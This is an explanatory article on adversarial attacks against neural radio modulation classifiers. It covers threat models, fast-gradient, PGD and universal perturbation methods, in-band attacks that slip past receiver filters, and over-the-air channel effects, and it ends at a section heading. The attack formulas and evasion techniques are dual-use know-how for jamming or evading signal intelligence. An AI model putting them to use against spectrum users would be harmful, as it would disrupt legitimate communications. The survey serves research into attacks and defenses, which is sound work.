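# Adversarial attacks on neural radio signal classifiers and spectrum sensors, and defenses against them

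## How neural networks classify radio signals, and who might attack them

Automatic modulation classification means identifying the scheme a transmitter used to put data on a radio wave, from the received signal alone. Spectrum sensing is the simpler task of deciding whether anyone is transmitting in a frequency band. Engineers long did both with statistics they derived by hand. Since about 2016, many have switched to deep neural networks, which learn useful features from labeled examples and do better on weak signals.

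Neural networks also brought a weakness already known from image recognition. An attacker can compute a small signal, called a perturbation, that causes a wrong answer when added to the network's input. Random noise of the same power would do far less harm. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* that modulation classifiers share this weakness. More recently, *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a generative diffusion model to clean the attacked signals.

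### Samples, modulation and the channel

A transmitter conveys data by altering a carrier, a steady wave at a chosen frequency. A receiver measures at regular instants how much of the incoming wave lines up with a cosine at the carrier frequency and how much with a sine. The first number is the in-phase component, I, and the second is the quadrature component, Q. Together they form one IQ sample, which engineers treat as a complex number whose length gives the wave's strength at that instant and whose angle gives its phase.

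Digital modulation assigns groups of bits to fixed points in the IQ plane. Each transmitted point is a symbol, and the full set of points is the constellation. Binary phase shift keying (BPSK) has two points, opposite each other, and carries one bit per symbol. Quadrature phase shift keying (QPSK) has four points a quarter turn apart and carries two bits. 16QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) has sixteen points in a square grid, so the signal's strength varies as well as its phase, and each symbol carries four bits. A denser constellation carries more bits per symbol, but its points lie closer together, so less noise can make a receiver confuse them. Analog schemes such as AM and FM vary the carrier continuously and have no constellation.

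A classifier never receives these points in tidy form. Transmitters smooth the jumps between symbols to stay within their band, which blends neighboring symbols together. Then comes the channel, meaning everything that happens to the signal on its way. The simplest model of it is

r(t) = c · s(t) + n(t),

where s is the transmitted signal, c a constant gain or loss, n random noise and r what the receiver records. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, point out how much this leaves out. The oscillators of transmitter and receiver drift apart, which sets the constellation spinning, and their clocks disagree about when a symbol begins. Echoes off buildings and vehicles arrive with delays and strengths of their own. An ordinary receiver estimates these distortions and removes most of them before it decodes. A modulation classifier often has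 to work on the raw samples, knowing little about the transmission in advance.

### Why a radio would want to know

Much of the civilian interest comes from spectrum sharing, where a band may belong to a primary user, such as a television broadcaster, and secondary users may transmit only when it is free. A secondary user that detects energy in the band has to know whose signal it is, since it must yield to the broadcaster but may compete with another secondary user. Knowing the modulation helps to tell the two apart. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) describes another use. Many links switch modulation as reception gets better or worse, and if the receiver can recognize the new scheme, the transmitter can avoid the overhead of announcing it. For network operators and regulators, *AI Empowered Communication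 and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that compare modulations to trace a source of interference, for example in ground-to-air links of civil aviation.

The other large use is interception. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) divides it into four steps: the interceptor tunes to the frequency, detects a signal, extracts features such as its modulation, and demodulates it into bits. Encryption protects the bits from the last step. An interceptor who fails at the third step is unlikely to obtain even the encrypted bits, and cannot match a jamming signal to the modulation.

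### One input through VT-CNN2

Most early studies of attacks used the same small convolutional network, VT-CNN2, which O'Shea and colleagues at Virginia Tech introduced as "CNN2". A convolutional layer slides short filters along its input and at each position computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter, so the output is large wherever the input resembles the filter's weights. Radio engineers had long used a similar tool, the matched filter, whose output peaks when the expected symbol passes by. O'Shea and colleagues reasoned that a convolutional network might learn such filters without anyone designing them.

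Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, describe their version closely enough to follow one input through it:

1. The input is 128 IQ samples in an array of two rows, I above Q, which makes 256 real numbers. A preliminary step scales them to an average power of one.
2. The first layer slides 256 filters along each row separately. Each filter spans seven samples (three in the original network), and zeros at both ends keep the length at 128. The output is 256 × 2 × 128 = 65,536 numbers, of which the network sets the negative ones to zero.
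3. The second layer has 80 filters that cover both rows at once. Only here do I and Q come together, and with them the phase. The output is 80 × 128 = 10,240 numbers.
4. A fully connected layer follows, with 256 units. Each forms a weighted sum of all 10,240 numbers, which takes about 2.6 million weights, roughly nine-tenths of the whole network.
5. The last layer has one unit for each modulation, 11 in all. A function called softmax turns their outputs into positive scores that add up to one, and the highest score gives the label.

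Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct label falls. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the input to increase the same loss.

With no attacker, O'Shea and colleagues' network averaged 87.4% accuracy over all noise levels, on a dataset that preceded the one in common use. At low signal-to-noise ratios, it was as accurate as systems with hand-made features even when its signals were 2.5 to 5 decibels weaker than theirs. At ratios above 5 decibels, it had no real advantage. On the later dataset, RML2016.10a, Huang and colleagues trained eight types of network ten times each. The best accuracy was 91.59%, from a recurrent network called an LSTM on fairly clean signals.

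Some of the remaining errors come from the signals themselves. 16QAM and 64QAM have overlapping constellations. Some wideband FM is misclassified as a form of AM because both carry speech in these datasets, and during a pause only the carrier remains. A short stretch of 8PSK may contain only constellation points that QPSK also has. Accuracy under attack should therefore be compared with accuracy without an attack, not with 100%.

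### The RadioML datasets

*Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) introduced a family of public datasets made with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for software radio. The company DeepSig distributes them under the name RadioML. Nearly every early attack study used the 2016 set RML2016.10a, which holds 11 modulations (eight digital and three analog) at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 decibels. *Deep Learning for RF Signal Classification in Unknown and Dynamic Spectrum Environments* (2019) reports 1,000 examples of each modulation at each ratio, which makes 220,000 in total. The literature often calls each example a "sample", although each consists of 128 IQ samples.

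RML2018.01A is larger, with 24 modulations and 1,024 IQ samples per example. DeepSig says it combines simulated channel effects with over-the-air recordings and contains two million examples, but *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* (Boegner, Gulati and colleagues, 2022) gives the number as 2.5 million.

Synthetic data are easier to justify in radio than in most fields. As O'Shea and colleagues argued, real transmitters generate their signals by a fixed procedure, which a simulator can follow exactly. Engineers also have well-tested models of fading, drift and noise. But a simulator misses the peculiarities of actual equipment and places. *Real-Time and Embedded Deep Learning on FPGA for RF Signal Classification* (2019) describes the GNU Radio data as free of any real channel or hardware impairments. Flowers and colleagues found the frequency offsets in RML2016.10a too limited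 for some of their tests and had to generate their own data.

Boegner and colleagues raise a subtler objection to the 2016 data. The simulator started its random impairments from the same seed for every modulation, so all of them passed through the same distortions. A network could learn to compensate for that one channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. They add that many of the weakest examples contain nothing learnable. They also trained a small and a large version of a modern image network on the 2018 set. Both reached about the same accuracy and eventually overfitted, a sign that the data were too simple for the networks.

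*The Importance of Being Earnest* (de Vrieze, Simić and Mähönen, 2018) shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its training and test signals differ. The researchers recorded 250,000 real transmissions in an office, some with laboratory instruments and some with cheap software-defined radios, and classified them with a support vector machine (a simpler learning method than a neural network) using hand-designed features. Accuracy was about 98% when training and test signals came from the same kind of equipment, and 93 to 94% when they did not. Interference from another transmitter lowered accuracy much more. A classifier trained without interference averaged about 70% when it was present, and about 40% when the interfering signal was 5 decibels weaker than the wanted one. Adding interference to the training data brought the average back above 95%. The researchers expected other classifiers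 to behave similarly but tested no neural networks. A neural network would probably lose accuracy under the same conditions, though the exact figures may differ.

DeepSig now offers the old datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to record real signals for new work. But the evidence on communication signals still comes mostly from simulation, with some over-the-air tests, according to Huang and colleagues. An attack result on RML2016.10a thus concerns a classifier that was trained and tested on signals from the same simulator.

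### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and means. In *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications*, Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of attack on a learning system. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, which they call causative, the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by changing labels. In an exploratory attack, the attacker observes how the target behaves and trains a copy of it, called a surrogate model. This does no damage by itself, but the attacker can use the surrogate to prepare a more harmful attack.

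None of this carries over unchanged from images to radio. An attacker on an online image classifier can submit pictures and read the labels it returns. Erpek and colleagues note that an attacker cannot query a radio this way and can only observe what it transmits. The attacker's recordings are noisy, and they differ from the target's because they came through a different channel. The labels may differ too. In their example, a secondary user learns to predict whether a band is busy. The attacker cannot see those predictions but can overhear the short acknowledgements that follow successful transmissions, so it learns to predict acknowledgements instead.

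Evasion attacks can be untargeted, aiming for any wrong label, or targeted, aiming for a particular one. An attack is usually called white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights, and black-box if the attacker has little or none. Definitions of "black-box" vary, however. Sadeghi and Larsson use the term for an attacker with no or limited knowledge of the classifier, whereas Flowers and colleagues use it for one who does not know the network but has full access to its training data. They also describe a much weaker attacker, who can obtain labels for only a limited number of inputs.

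The strongest attacks also assume that the attacker has the exact received samples and can align the perturbation with each one. Zhang and colleagues list these assumptions separately from knowledge of the network, and they are often harder to satisfy. Whether an attacker can satisfy them depends largely on where the perturbation enters, and Flowers and colleagues distinguish three such places.

An attacker can alter the classifier's input directly by changing the digital samples just before the network processes them. The perturbation does not pass through a radio channel, so it arrives exactly as computed, and it does not affect any other receiver. Most research on attacks against image classifiers works this way, as do Sadeghi and Larsson's experiments. This setting shows the worst that can happen to a classifier, but taken literally it requires the attacker to have already broken into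 the receiver, and such an attacker may have simpler options.

**The transmitter** can add the perturbation to its own signal, which Flowers and colleagues call "self protect". The two are synchronized because they leave the same antenna together. But the perturbation must then pass through the channel, where noise and distortion may spoil it, and it also reaches the intended receiver.

**A separate emitter** can send the perturbation, which then combines with the transmitter's signal only at the classifier's antenna. Flowers and colleagues envision one powerful device that disguises the signals of several small, battery-limited transmitters. A hostile jammer would also be a separate emitter. Such a device can hardly align its signal with another transmitter's to the exact sample, so it needs a perturbation that works at any time shift.

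Calling someone an "attacker" here does not imply that they are in the wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the same mathematics in two settings. In the civilian one, a jammer near the transmitter decodes its signal and sends perturbations in real time, causing a legitimate receiver to misjudge the modulation. In the military one, a unit perturbs its own transmissions so that an enemy listening in cannot identify them. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) takes the listener's side in the military setting, where the allied forces are the eavesdroppers and the defense is meant to keep their classifier working. Hameed and colleagues take the transmitter's side and call their perturbations defensive. Flowers and colleagues take neither side. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% therefore harms a spectrum user who depends on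 the classifier, but protects a transmitter if an eavesdropper is the one using it. A defense that restores the accuracy helps whoever is using the classifier.

The two roles differ in what counts as success, because a hiding transmitter must keep its message readable and a jammer need not. Otherwise, the transmitter could hide perfectly by sending noise. It is therefore also judged by its bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly. Hameed and colleagues remark that attacking a legitimate receiver is easier in this respect. The jammer's task is harder in another way, since it seldom knows the signal in advance, while the hiding transmitter always does.

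### How strong is a perturbation?

Three power ratios recur in this literature, usually in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is signal power divided by noise power. Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation-to-signal ratio, PSR, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio, PNR, which divide the perturbation's power by that of the signal and of the noise. The noise cancels when one multiplies PSR by SNR, and in decibels the product becomes a sum:

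PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB].

If a signal has power 1 and the noise has power 0.1, the SNR is 10 dB. A perturbation of power 0.01 then has a PSR of −20 dB and a PNR of −20 + 10 = −10 dB, so it is ten times weaker than the noise already at the receiver.

Sadeghi and Larsson suggest treating a perturbation as more or less imperceptible when its PNR is at most 1, or 0 dB, by analogy with image changes too small for the eye to see. The analogy is loose, because at an SNR of −10 dB, a perturbation with a PNR of 0 dB is as strong as the noise and therefore ten times as strong as the signal. Imperceptibility also doesn't matter for a transmitter in hiding. Hameed and colleagues limit the perturbation because it raises the bit error rate, not because someone might notice it.

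There is also a trap in applying the formula to RadioML. The examples in the dataset already contain noise, so the measured power of an example is signal plus noise. If ‖x‖² is the energy of the example and ε² that of the perturbation, the noise accounts for ‖x‖²/(SNR + 1), with SNR as a plain ratio, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly compute

PNR = ε² (SNR + 1) / ‖x‖².

At 10 dB the added 1 hardly matters, since it raises the factor from 10 to 11, an increase of 0.4 dB. At 0 dB it doubles the factor.

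Flowers and colleagues state the strength of an attack as E<sub>s</sub>/E<sub>j</sub>, the ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy. This is the inverse of PSR, so 10 dB on their scale is a PSR of −10 dB, and a higher figure means a weaker attack. SNR also has more than one definition. Boegner and colleagues measure signal energy per symbol, while modem designers often measure it per bit. The two measures are equal for BPSK, which carries one bit per symbol. A 16QAM symbol carries four bits, so 10 dB per bit is 16 dB per symbol.

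## Computing a small perturbation that changes the predicted modulation

Let x be the 256 numbers that enter VT-CNN2 and r a perturbation added to them. An attacker who knows the whole network would like the weakest r that changes the answer:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

The norm ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so its square is the perturbation's energy. Sadeghi and Larsson consider it the natural measure for radio, where the relevant quantity is power. Image research often instead limits the largest absolute entry, ‖r‖∞, and many radio studies have done the same.

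The problem is hard to solve exactly, partly because the predicted label stays constant as the input changes and then jumps at a boundary. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show how to change the input. As Hameed and colleagues explain, attackers therefore work with a smooth quantity. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss often used to train the classifier. For a signal with correct label y, this loss is −log p, where p is the score the network gives to y.

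### The fast gradient method

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written g here, is a list of 256 slopes. Each one gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the attacker increased that input number. Software obtains all of them in a single backward pass through the network, much as it does for the weights during training. For a small perturbation the loss is nearly linear:

L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + r·g,

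where r·g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Among all perturbations of length ε, the one pointing along g makes this sum largest. The untargeted fast gradient method (FGM) therefore uses

r = ε g / ‖g‖₂.

In a targeted attack, for instance to make QPSK pass for AM, the gradient is that of the loss for the desired label, and the attacker moves against it to make that loss smaller:

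r = −ε g<sub>target</sub> / ‖g<sub>target</sub>‖₂.

If the limit applies to the largest entry, the best choice is to move every entry by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives r = ε sign(g), the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

The linear formula also shows why random noise is a weak attack. A random perturbation of the same length typically has a product with g only 1/√256, or one-sixteenth, as large, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it. Noise would therefore need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to change the loss by the same amount. This estimate applies only to perturbations small enough for the linear approximation to hold. At higher power, Flowers and colleagues measured a smaller gap. On a version of VT-CNN2 trained on RML2016.10a, an FGSM perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB pushed accuracy below random guessing (about 9% with 11 modulations), and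 Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power for the same effect.

They also tested single signals with increasingly strong perturbations. The network misclassified a 16QAM signal once the PSR passed about −30 dB, but it classified a BPSK signal correctly until about −15 dB. As the perturbation grew, the network labeled the BPSK signal as other constellation-based modulations of increasingly high order. At high perturbation power, it labeled the 16QAM signal as 64QAM. Two signals are too few to show average behavior, but these results fit the expectation that a targeted attack is easier between related modulations than between unrelated ones.

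### From a power ratio to a step size

An attacker sets the perturbation's strength in decibels, but the formulas use ε. Suppose the signal arrives at an SNR of 10 dB and the attacker allows a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is then −10 + 10 = 0 dB, so the perturbation has the same power as the noise.

Flowers and colleagues scale the signal so that each symbol has an energy of 1, spread over 8 samples. At every sample, sign(g) is ±1 in I and ±1 in Q, which gives a power of 1 + 1 = 2 and an energy per symbol of 8 × 2 = 16. Multiplying by ε multiplies this energy by ε². The attacker may spend one-tenth of the signal's energy, so

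16 ε² = 0.1, and ε = √(0.1/16) ≈ 0.079.

The ε needed for a given PSR depends on how the signal is scaled. A signal with an energy of 1 over 8 samples has an average power of 1/8. If the average power is 1 instead, the same PSR of −10 dB requires 2ε² = 0.1, or ε ≈ 0.224. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 has a PSR of about −8 dB under the first scaling and about −17 dB under the second. Many papers report only ε, and without the scaling a reader cannot tell how strong the attack was.

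A limit on ‖r‖₂ converts more directly. The earlier PNR formula for RadioML examples, solved for ε, becomes

ε = ‖x‖₂ √(PNR / (SNR + 1)),

with both ratios as plain numbers. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, this makes the perturbation about 0.30 times as long as the example.

A step of 0.079 is much larger than the 0.007 used in a famous image attack, in which an imperceptible change made a network misclassify a panda. Flowers and colleagues point out that the image network had at least 196,608 input values, while theirs had only 256. In the linear formula, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so an attacker who can change more values may need only a smaller change to each.

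They tested this idea on three versions of the network that differed only in input length: 128, 256 and 512 IQ samples. With almost no perturbation, the longest input gave the best accuracy. The 256-sample input overtook it above a PSR of −55 dB, and above −15 dB the order was fully reversed, with the shortest input the most accurate. Lengthening the input to gain accuracy on weak signals therefore also makes the network easier to attack.

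### Repeated steps

A single gradient describes the loss only in the neighborhood of x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and computes a new gradient after each:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = Π( x<sub>t</sub> + α sign(g<sub>t</sub>) ).

Here α is the step length, g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient at the current point, and Π projects the result back to within the permitted distance of the original signal. If the limit applies to single entries, Π clips each entry that differs from its original value by more than ε. If it applies to total energy, Π shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, rescale the perturbation to exactly ε even when it is shorter, so that every perturbation has the PNR they report. Although the method is called projected gradient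 descent, the untargeted attack increases the loss.

PGD needs one backward pass per step, but its stronger attacks are usually worth the extra computation. *Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 steps of PGD with the single step of FGSM on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 12 dB. With the same limit on each entry, PGD changed clearly more correct labels. A common variant, the momentum iterative method, adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each new one, which helps the attack continue where the latest gradient alone would make no progress.

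FGM and PGD maximize the classifier's loss at a fixed perturbation power. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, both developed for image recognition, instead look for the lowest-power perturbation that changes the label, which is closer to the original problem.

DeepFool applies the straight-line approximation to the network's scores before softmax. If z<sub>y</sub> is the score of the current label and z<sub>k</sub> that of another, the distance to the boundary between the two labels is roughly z<sub>y</sub> − z<sub>k</sub> divided by the length of the gradient of that difference. The attacker computes this distance for every other label, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes.

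Carlini and Wagner's attack instead minimizes ‖r‖₂² + c·h(x + r). The term h is large while the correct label has the highest score and shrinks as a wrong label overtakes it. The constant c weights misclassification against perturbation energy, and the attacker usually tries several values. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) use this attack against modulation classifiers, alongside FGSM, PGD and the momentum method, in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*.

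Such optimization takes longer but can reduce the perturbation power. The survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) cites a comparison on modulation classifiers in which L-BFGS, an older optimization attack, needed less perturbation power than FGSM.

### The weakest perturbation, found by bisection

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson wanted perturbations nearly as economical as those from a full optimization, at close to the price of FGM. FGM has two weaknesses for this purpose. It always spends the whole permitted power, even when less would do, and it follows only one direction. Their first algorithm addresses both:

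1. For each of the 11 modulations, compute the gradient of the loss for that label, scale it to length one and reverse it. The result is a direction in which the signal comes to look more like that modulation to the network.
2. Find how far to go in each direction by bisection. Begin with the range from zero to the largest permitted length and test the midpoint. If the network still gives the correct label, discard the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. Continue until the range is as narrow as desired.
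3. Choose the direction that needed the shortest length, and use that length.

If the maximum is 1 and the label changes at 0.3, the midpoints are 0.5 (label changed), 0.25 (unchanged), 0.375 (changed) and so on. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth. Searching all 11 directions takes 11 gradients and about 110 runs of the network.

The second step tests only whether the label is wrong, so the attacker will accept a signal that is pushed toward AM but becomes 8PSK on the way. Bisection also assumes that once a label changes, it stays changed farther along the same line. This may not always hold, since more perturbation did not always take Flowers and colleagues' 16QAM signal further from its correct label. If the assumption fails, the algorithm may find a crossing that is not the nearest one.

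Sadeghi and Larsson ran the attack on VT-CNN2 at three SNRs. At all three, accuracy fell to zero by the time the perturbation was about as strong as the noise. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced accuracy considerably. This was the first clear evidence that an attacker who knows every weight and every received sample needs little power, but it came from only one small network.

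### One perturbation for many signals

A jammer seldom knows the signal in advance, so a universal perturbation, computed once and effective against most signals, is more useful. The existing method for images was slow because it built the perturbation by repeatedly solving the single-input problem for each input in a collection. Sadeghi and Larsson's second algorithm uses one matrix calculation instead.

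The attacker takes N example signals and computes for each the gradient of the loss for its correct label, scaled to length one. Call these directions n<sub>1</sub> to n<sub>N</sub>. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix with N rows and 256 columns. Its first principal component is the unit vector v that makes

(n<sub>1</sub>·v)² + (n<sub>2</sub>·v)² + … + (n<sub>N</sub>·v)²

as large as possible. In other words, v is the single direction that the individual gradients have most in common. The universal perturbation is v multiplied by the largest permitted length.

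Because the terms in the sum are squared, v and −v give the same total, although to a first approximation one raises the loss wherever the other lowers it. The published steps include no rule for choosing between them, but an attacker can test both on a few recorded signals. A more direct method is to increase the average loss over many signals by repeated gradient steps. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) describes versions of both methods for neural channel decoders, which are networks that recover the transmitted message from a noisy signal. It describes the direct method as flexible and powerful but computationally demanding.

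The matrix calculation's clearest advantage in 2018 was speed. With 50 example signals at an SNR of 10 dB, it took 0.3 seconds at every power level, while the image method took 20.5 seconds at a PSR of −10 dB and 30.5 seconds at −20 dB. The image method's perturbations also fooled VT-CNN2 less often.

At a PSR of −10 dB, the new universal perturbation cut the network's accuracy by about half, while Gaussian noise of equal power did far less harm. For a signal at an SNR of 10 dB, this PSR corresponds to a PNR of 0 dB, the level at which perturbations tailored to each signal left no correct answers. The attack is therefore considerably weaker when the attacker doesn't know the signal. Later researchers narrowed the task by computing a separate universal perturbation for each modulation.

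A separate emitter that knows the signal must still time its perturbation to line up with the classifier's input, because a tailored perturbation has a specific value for each input sample. The classifier cuts its 128 samples out of a continuous stream at a point the emitter does not know. Travel time adds to the uncertainty. At a million samples per second, an error of 300 meters in the assumed distance shifts the perturbation by one sample. With 8 samples per symbol, a shift of a few samples moves it from the middle of one symbol to the edge of the next.

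The emitter can repeat a 128-sample perturbation continuously. Any 128 consecutive samples the classifier takes then contain the whole perturbation, but possibly with a circular shift, meaning that it starts in the middle and wraps around to the beginning. Sadeghi and Larsson applied random circular shifts to their universal perturbations and found that the shifted perturbations were nearly as harmful as aligned ones, even when computed on a different network. A plausible reason is that convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position, so a pattern that disturbs them in one place will also disturb them in another.

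### Results on newer networks

VT-CNN2 is small and old by present standards, but larger networks are also vulnerable. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, attacked a ResNet18, a much deeper network with shortcut connections around its layers, trained to distinguish 26 modulations from 1,024 IQ samples at a time. At an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB, FGSM changed the label of 91.88% of the signals that the network had classified correctly. Ten steps of PGD changed 97.65%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack 97.01%.

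These perturbations had one-hundredth of the signal's power, a tenth as much as the universal perturbation that halved VT-CNN2's accuracy. ResNet18 is not necessarily the weaker network, because the attacker tailored each perturbation to its signal, the inputs were eight times as long, and the 26 modulations included easily confused pairs such as 128QAM and 256QAM. Input length probably mattered, given what Flowers and colleagues found, but no one has separated the effects of these differences.

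*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) reports a similar drop in accuracy on an easier task. Its residual network, also fed with 1,024 IQ samples, classified six kinds of strong, clean signal without error. PGD with a limit of 0.1 on each entry reduced its accuracy to about 33%, compared with 17% for guessing. The paper does not give a PSR or the exact normalization of the samples, so the relative power of this perturbation cannot be compared with that of the others.

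They also describe a setting in which direct access to the input is more plausible than it once seemed. In Open RAN, which builds mobile networks from different vendors' components, received samples may pass between components for processing or training, or be stored at the edge of the network. An attacker could alter them there without transmitting anything.

The methods from 2018 are still in use. Owfi and colleagues compute five attacks on 11 networks to train and test a defense, and one of the five is Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation. Other recent tests add AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* applies it to a ResNet, along with DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and several forms of PGD.

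### Keeping the perturbation inside the signal's band

All of the attacks so far change each number in the input independently. But a radio signal with 8 samples per symbol changes gradually from one sample to the next and occupies only a small part of the frequencies that the samples could represent. An FGSM perturbation can jump from +ε to −ε between neighboring samples, which introduces high frequencies that the signal lacks.

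This gives the receiver an easy remedy. Ordinary receivers already filter out whatever lies outside the wanted band. For a linear filter H,

H(x + r) = H(x) + H(r),

so the filter treats the signal and the perturbation separately. The signal passes almost unchanged, and only the part of the perturbation that shares its band gets through. Energy outside the band also shows up on a spectrum display, where it may reveal that an attack is under way.

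A transmitter hiding its own signal still has a reason to put the perturbation outside the signal's band. Its intended receiver filters the signal, so a perturbation there does little harm to the message. *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks* (2020) reports that an earlier attack did this, assuming that the eavesdropper samples a wider band than the signal needs. An eavesdropper can counter the attack by filtering too. A perturbation inside the band gets through the eavesdropper's filter, but it also reaches the intended receiver.

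DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, tried to manage this trade-off by training a neural network to generate perturbations using a weighted sum of three losses. The first loss increased with the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation, the second with errors at the intended receiver, and the third, which was new, with the difference between the perturbation's spectrum and the signal's.

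The Huber loss, which is less sensitive to extreme values than a squared difference, was one of two measures of spectral difference tested. It kept the perturbation within the band much better than the other measure but, with the same loss weights, caused far more bit errors. Giving more weight to communication reduced the errors and barely changed the spectrum, but the eavesdropper then recognized the modulation more often.

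Attackers can also keep most of the perturbation within the signal's band from the start. In *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) do this by optimizing the perturbation's spectrum instead of its samples. They start with random values at the frequencies the signal occupies and zeros elsewhere. In each of 50 iterations, they convert the spectrum into samples with an inverse Fourier transform, clip the samples to the permitted size, add them to the signal, and use the gradient of the loss to adjust the spectrum. Only the clipping can put energy outside the band, and it adds little.

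On simulated signals of eight modulations, between a quarter and a third of the energy of FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations lay outside the signal's band, compared with about one-hundredth for the new attack. With the same limit on each entry of the perturbation, the new attack was stronger than PGD at low SNRs and slightly weaker above 10 dB. It takes longer to compute, which is a drawback for a transmitter that needs a new perturbation for every stretch of signal.

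Wen and colleagues put a filter in front of the classifier. It passed only the 135 kHz that their signals occupied, out of the 200 kHz that the samples covered. Their attack is a form of PGD that filters the gradient before taking its sign, so that each step favors frequencies that the filter passes. It then sets the perturbation to zero except at the samples that most influence the classifier's decision. All five attacks in their comparison started at a PSR of −20 dB.

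| Attack | Labels changed, no filter | Labels changed, with filter | PSR lost in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.88% | 41.08% | 1.59 dB |
| PGD | 97.65% | 44.62% | 1.38 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.01% | 45.26% | 1.25 dB |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.55% | 44.07% | 1.47 dB |
| In-band PGD (Wen and colleagues) | 92.84% | 90.17% | 0.27 dB |

The last column is surprising. A loss of 1.59 dB means the FGSM perturbation kept about 69% of its power relative to the signal, yet its success fell by more than half. The loss of power seems too small to explain this. More likely, the classifier was especially sensitive to frequencies where the signal has almost no energy, and the ordinary attacks had exploited that sensitivity.

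The filter therefore works well against attackers who ignore it, but an attacker who plans for it can avoid almost all of its effect. This is not difficult, because a useful filter must let the signal through, and whoever transmits the signal knows its bandwidth. The attacker did not need to guess the exact filter design either. The in-band attack still changed 87.9% to 90.2% of the labels across four types of filter and three bandwidths from 135 to 155 kHz.

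## Sending the perturbation through a real radio channel

An attacker who cannot alter the classifier's input directly has to transmit the perturbation, and the channel changes it on the way. Early studies mostly ignored this, allowing for noise at the receiver but not for path loss or fading between the attacker and the receiver, as Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues noted in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020). Path loss is the drop in power with distance. Fading is the further variation in strength as echoes of a signal reinforce or cancel one another.

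### Two signals, two channels

Suppose a transmitter sends the samples s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on, while an attacker elsewhere sends a perturbation δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub> and so on at the same instants. At instant k the receiver records

x<sub>k</sub> + r<sub>k</sub> = c<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub> + h<sub>k</sub> δ<sub>k</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>,

where c<sub>k</sub> describes the channel from the transmitter, h<sub>k</sub> the channel from the attacker, and n<sub>k</sub> the noise. Without the attack, the receiver would record x<sub>k</sub> = c<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub> + n<sub>k</sub>. The perturbation that reaches the network is therefore h<sub>k</sub> δ<sub>k</sub>, not δ<sub>k</sub>. Each channel value is a complex number. Its length a scales the sample, and its angle φ rotates it in the IQ plane.

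An attacker who ignores the channel sends δ along the gradient g, as the fast gradient method (FGM) prescribes. If h is the same for every sample, the linear estimate of the rise in loss becomes

r·g = a cos φ ‖δ‖₂ ‖g‖₂.

The factor a reduces the perturbation's power, and a stronger transmitter can make up for it. The factor cos φ is harder to compensate for. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees the perturbation lowers the classifier's loss, making it more certain of the correct label, and extra power strengthens this unwanted effect. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 centimeters, so an error of 1.5 centimeters in the assumed path length rotates the perturbation by 90 degrees.

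A strong perturbation can still cause errors after an unfavorable phase rotation, as any strong interference can, but it then has no advantage over ordinary jamming.

### Correcting for a known channel

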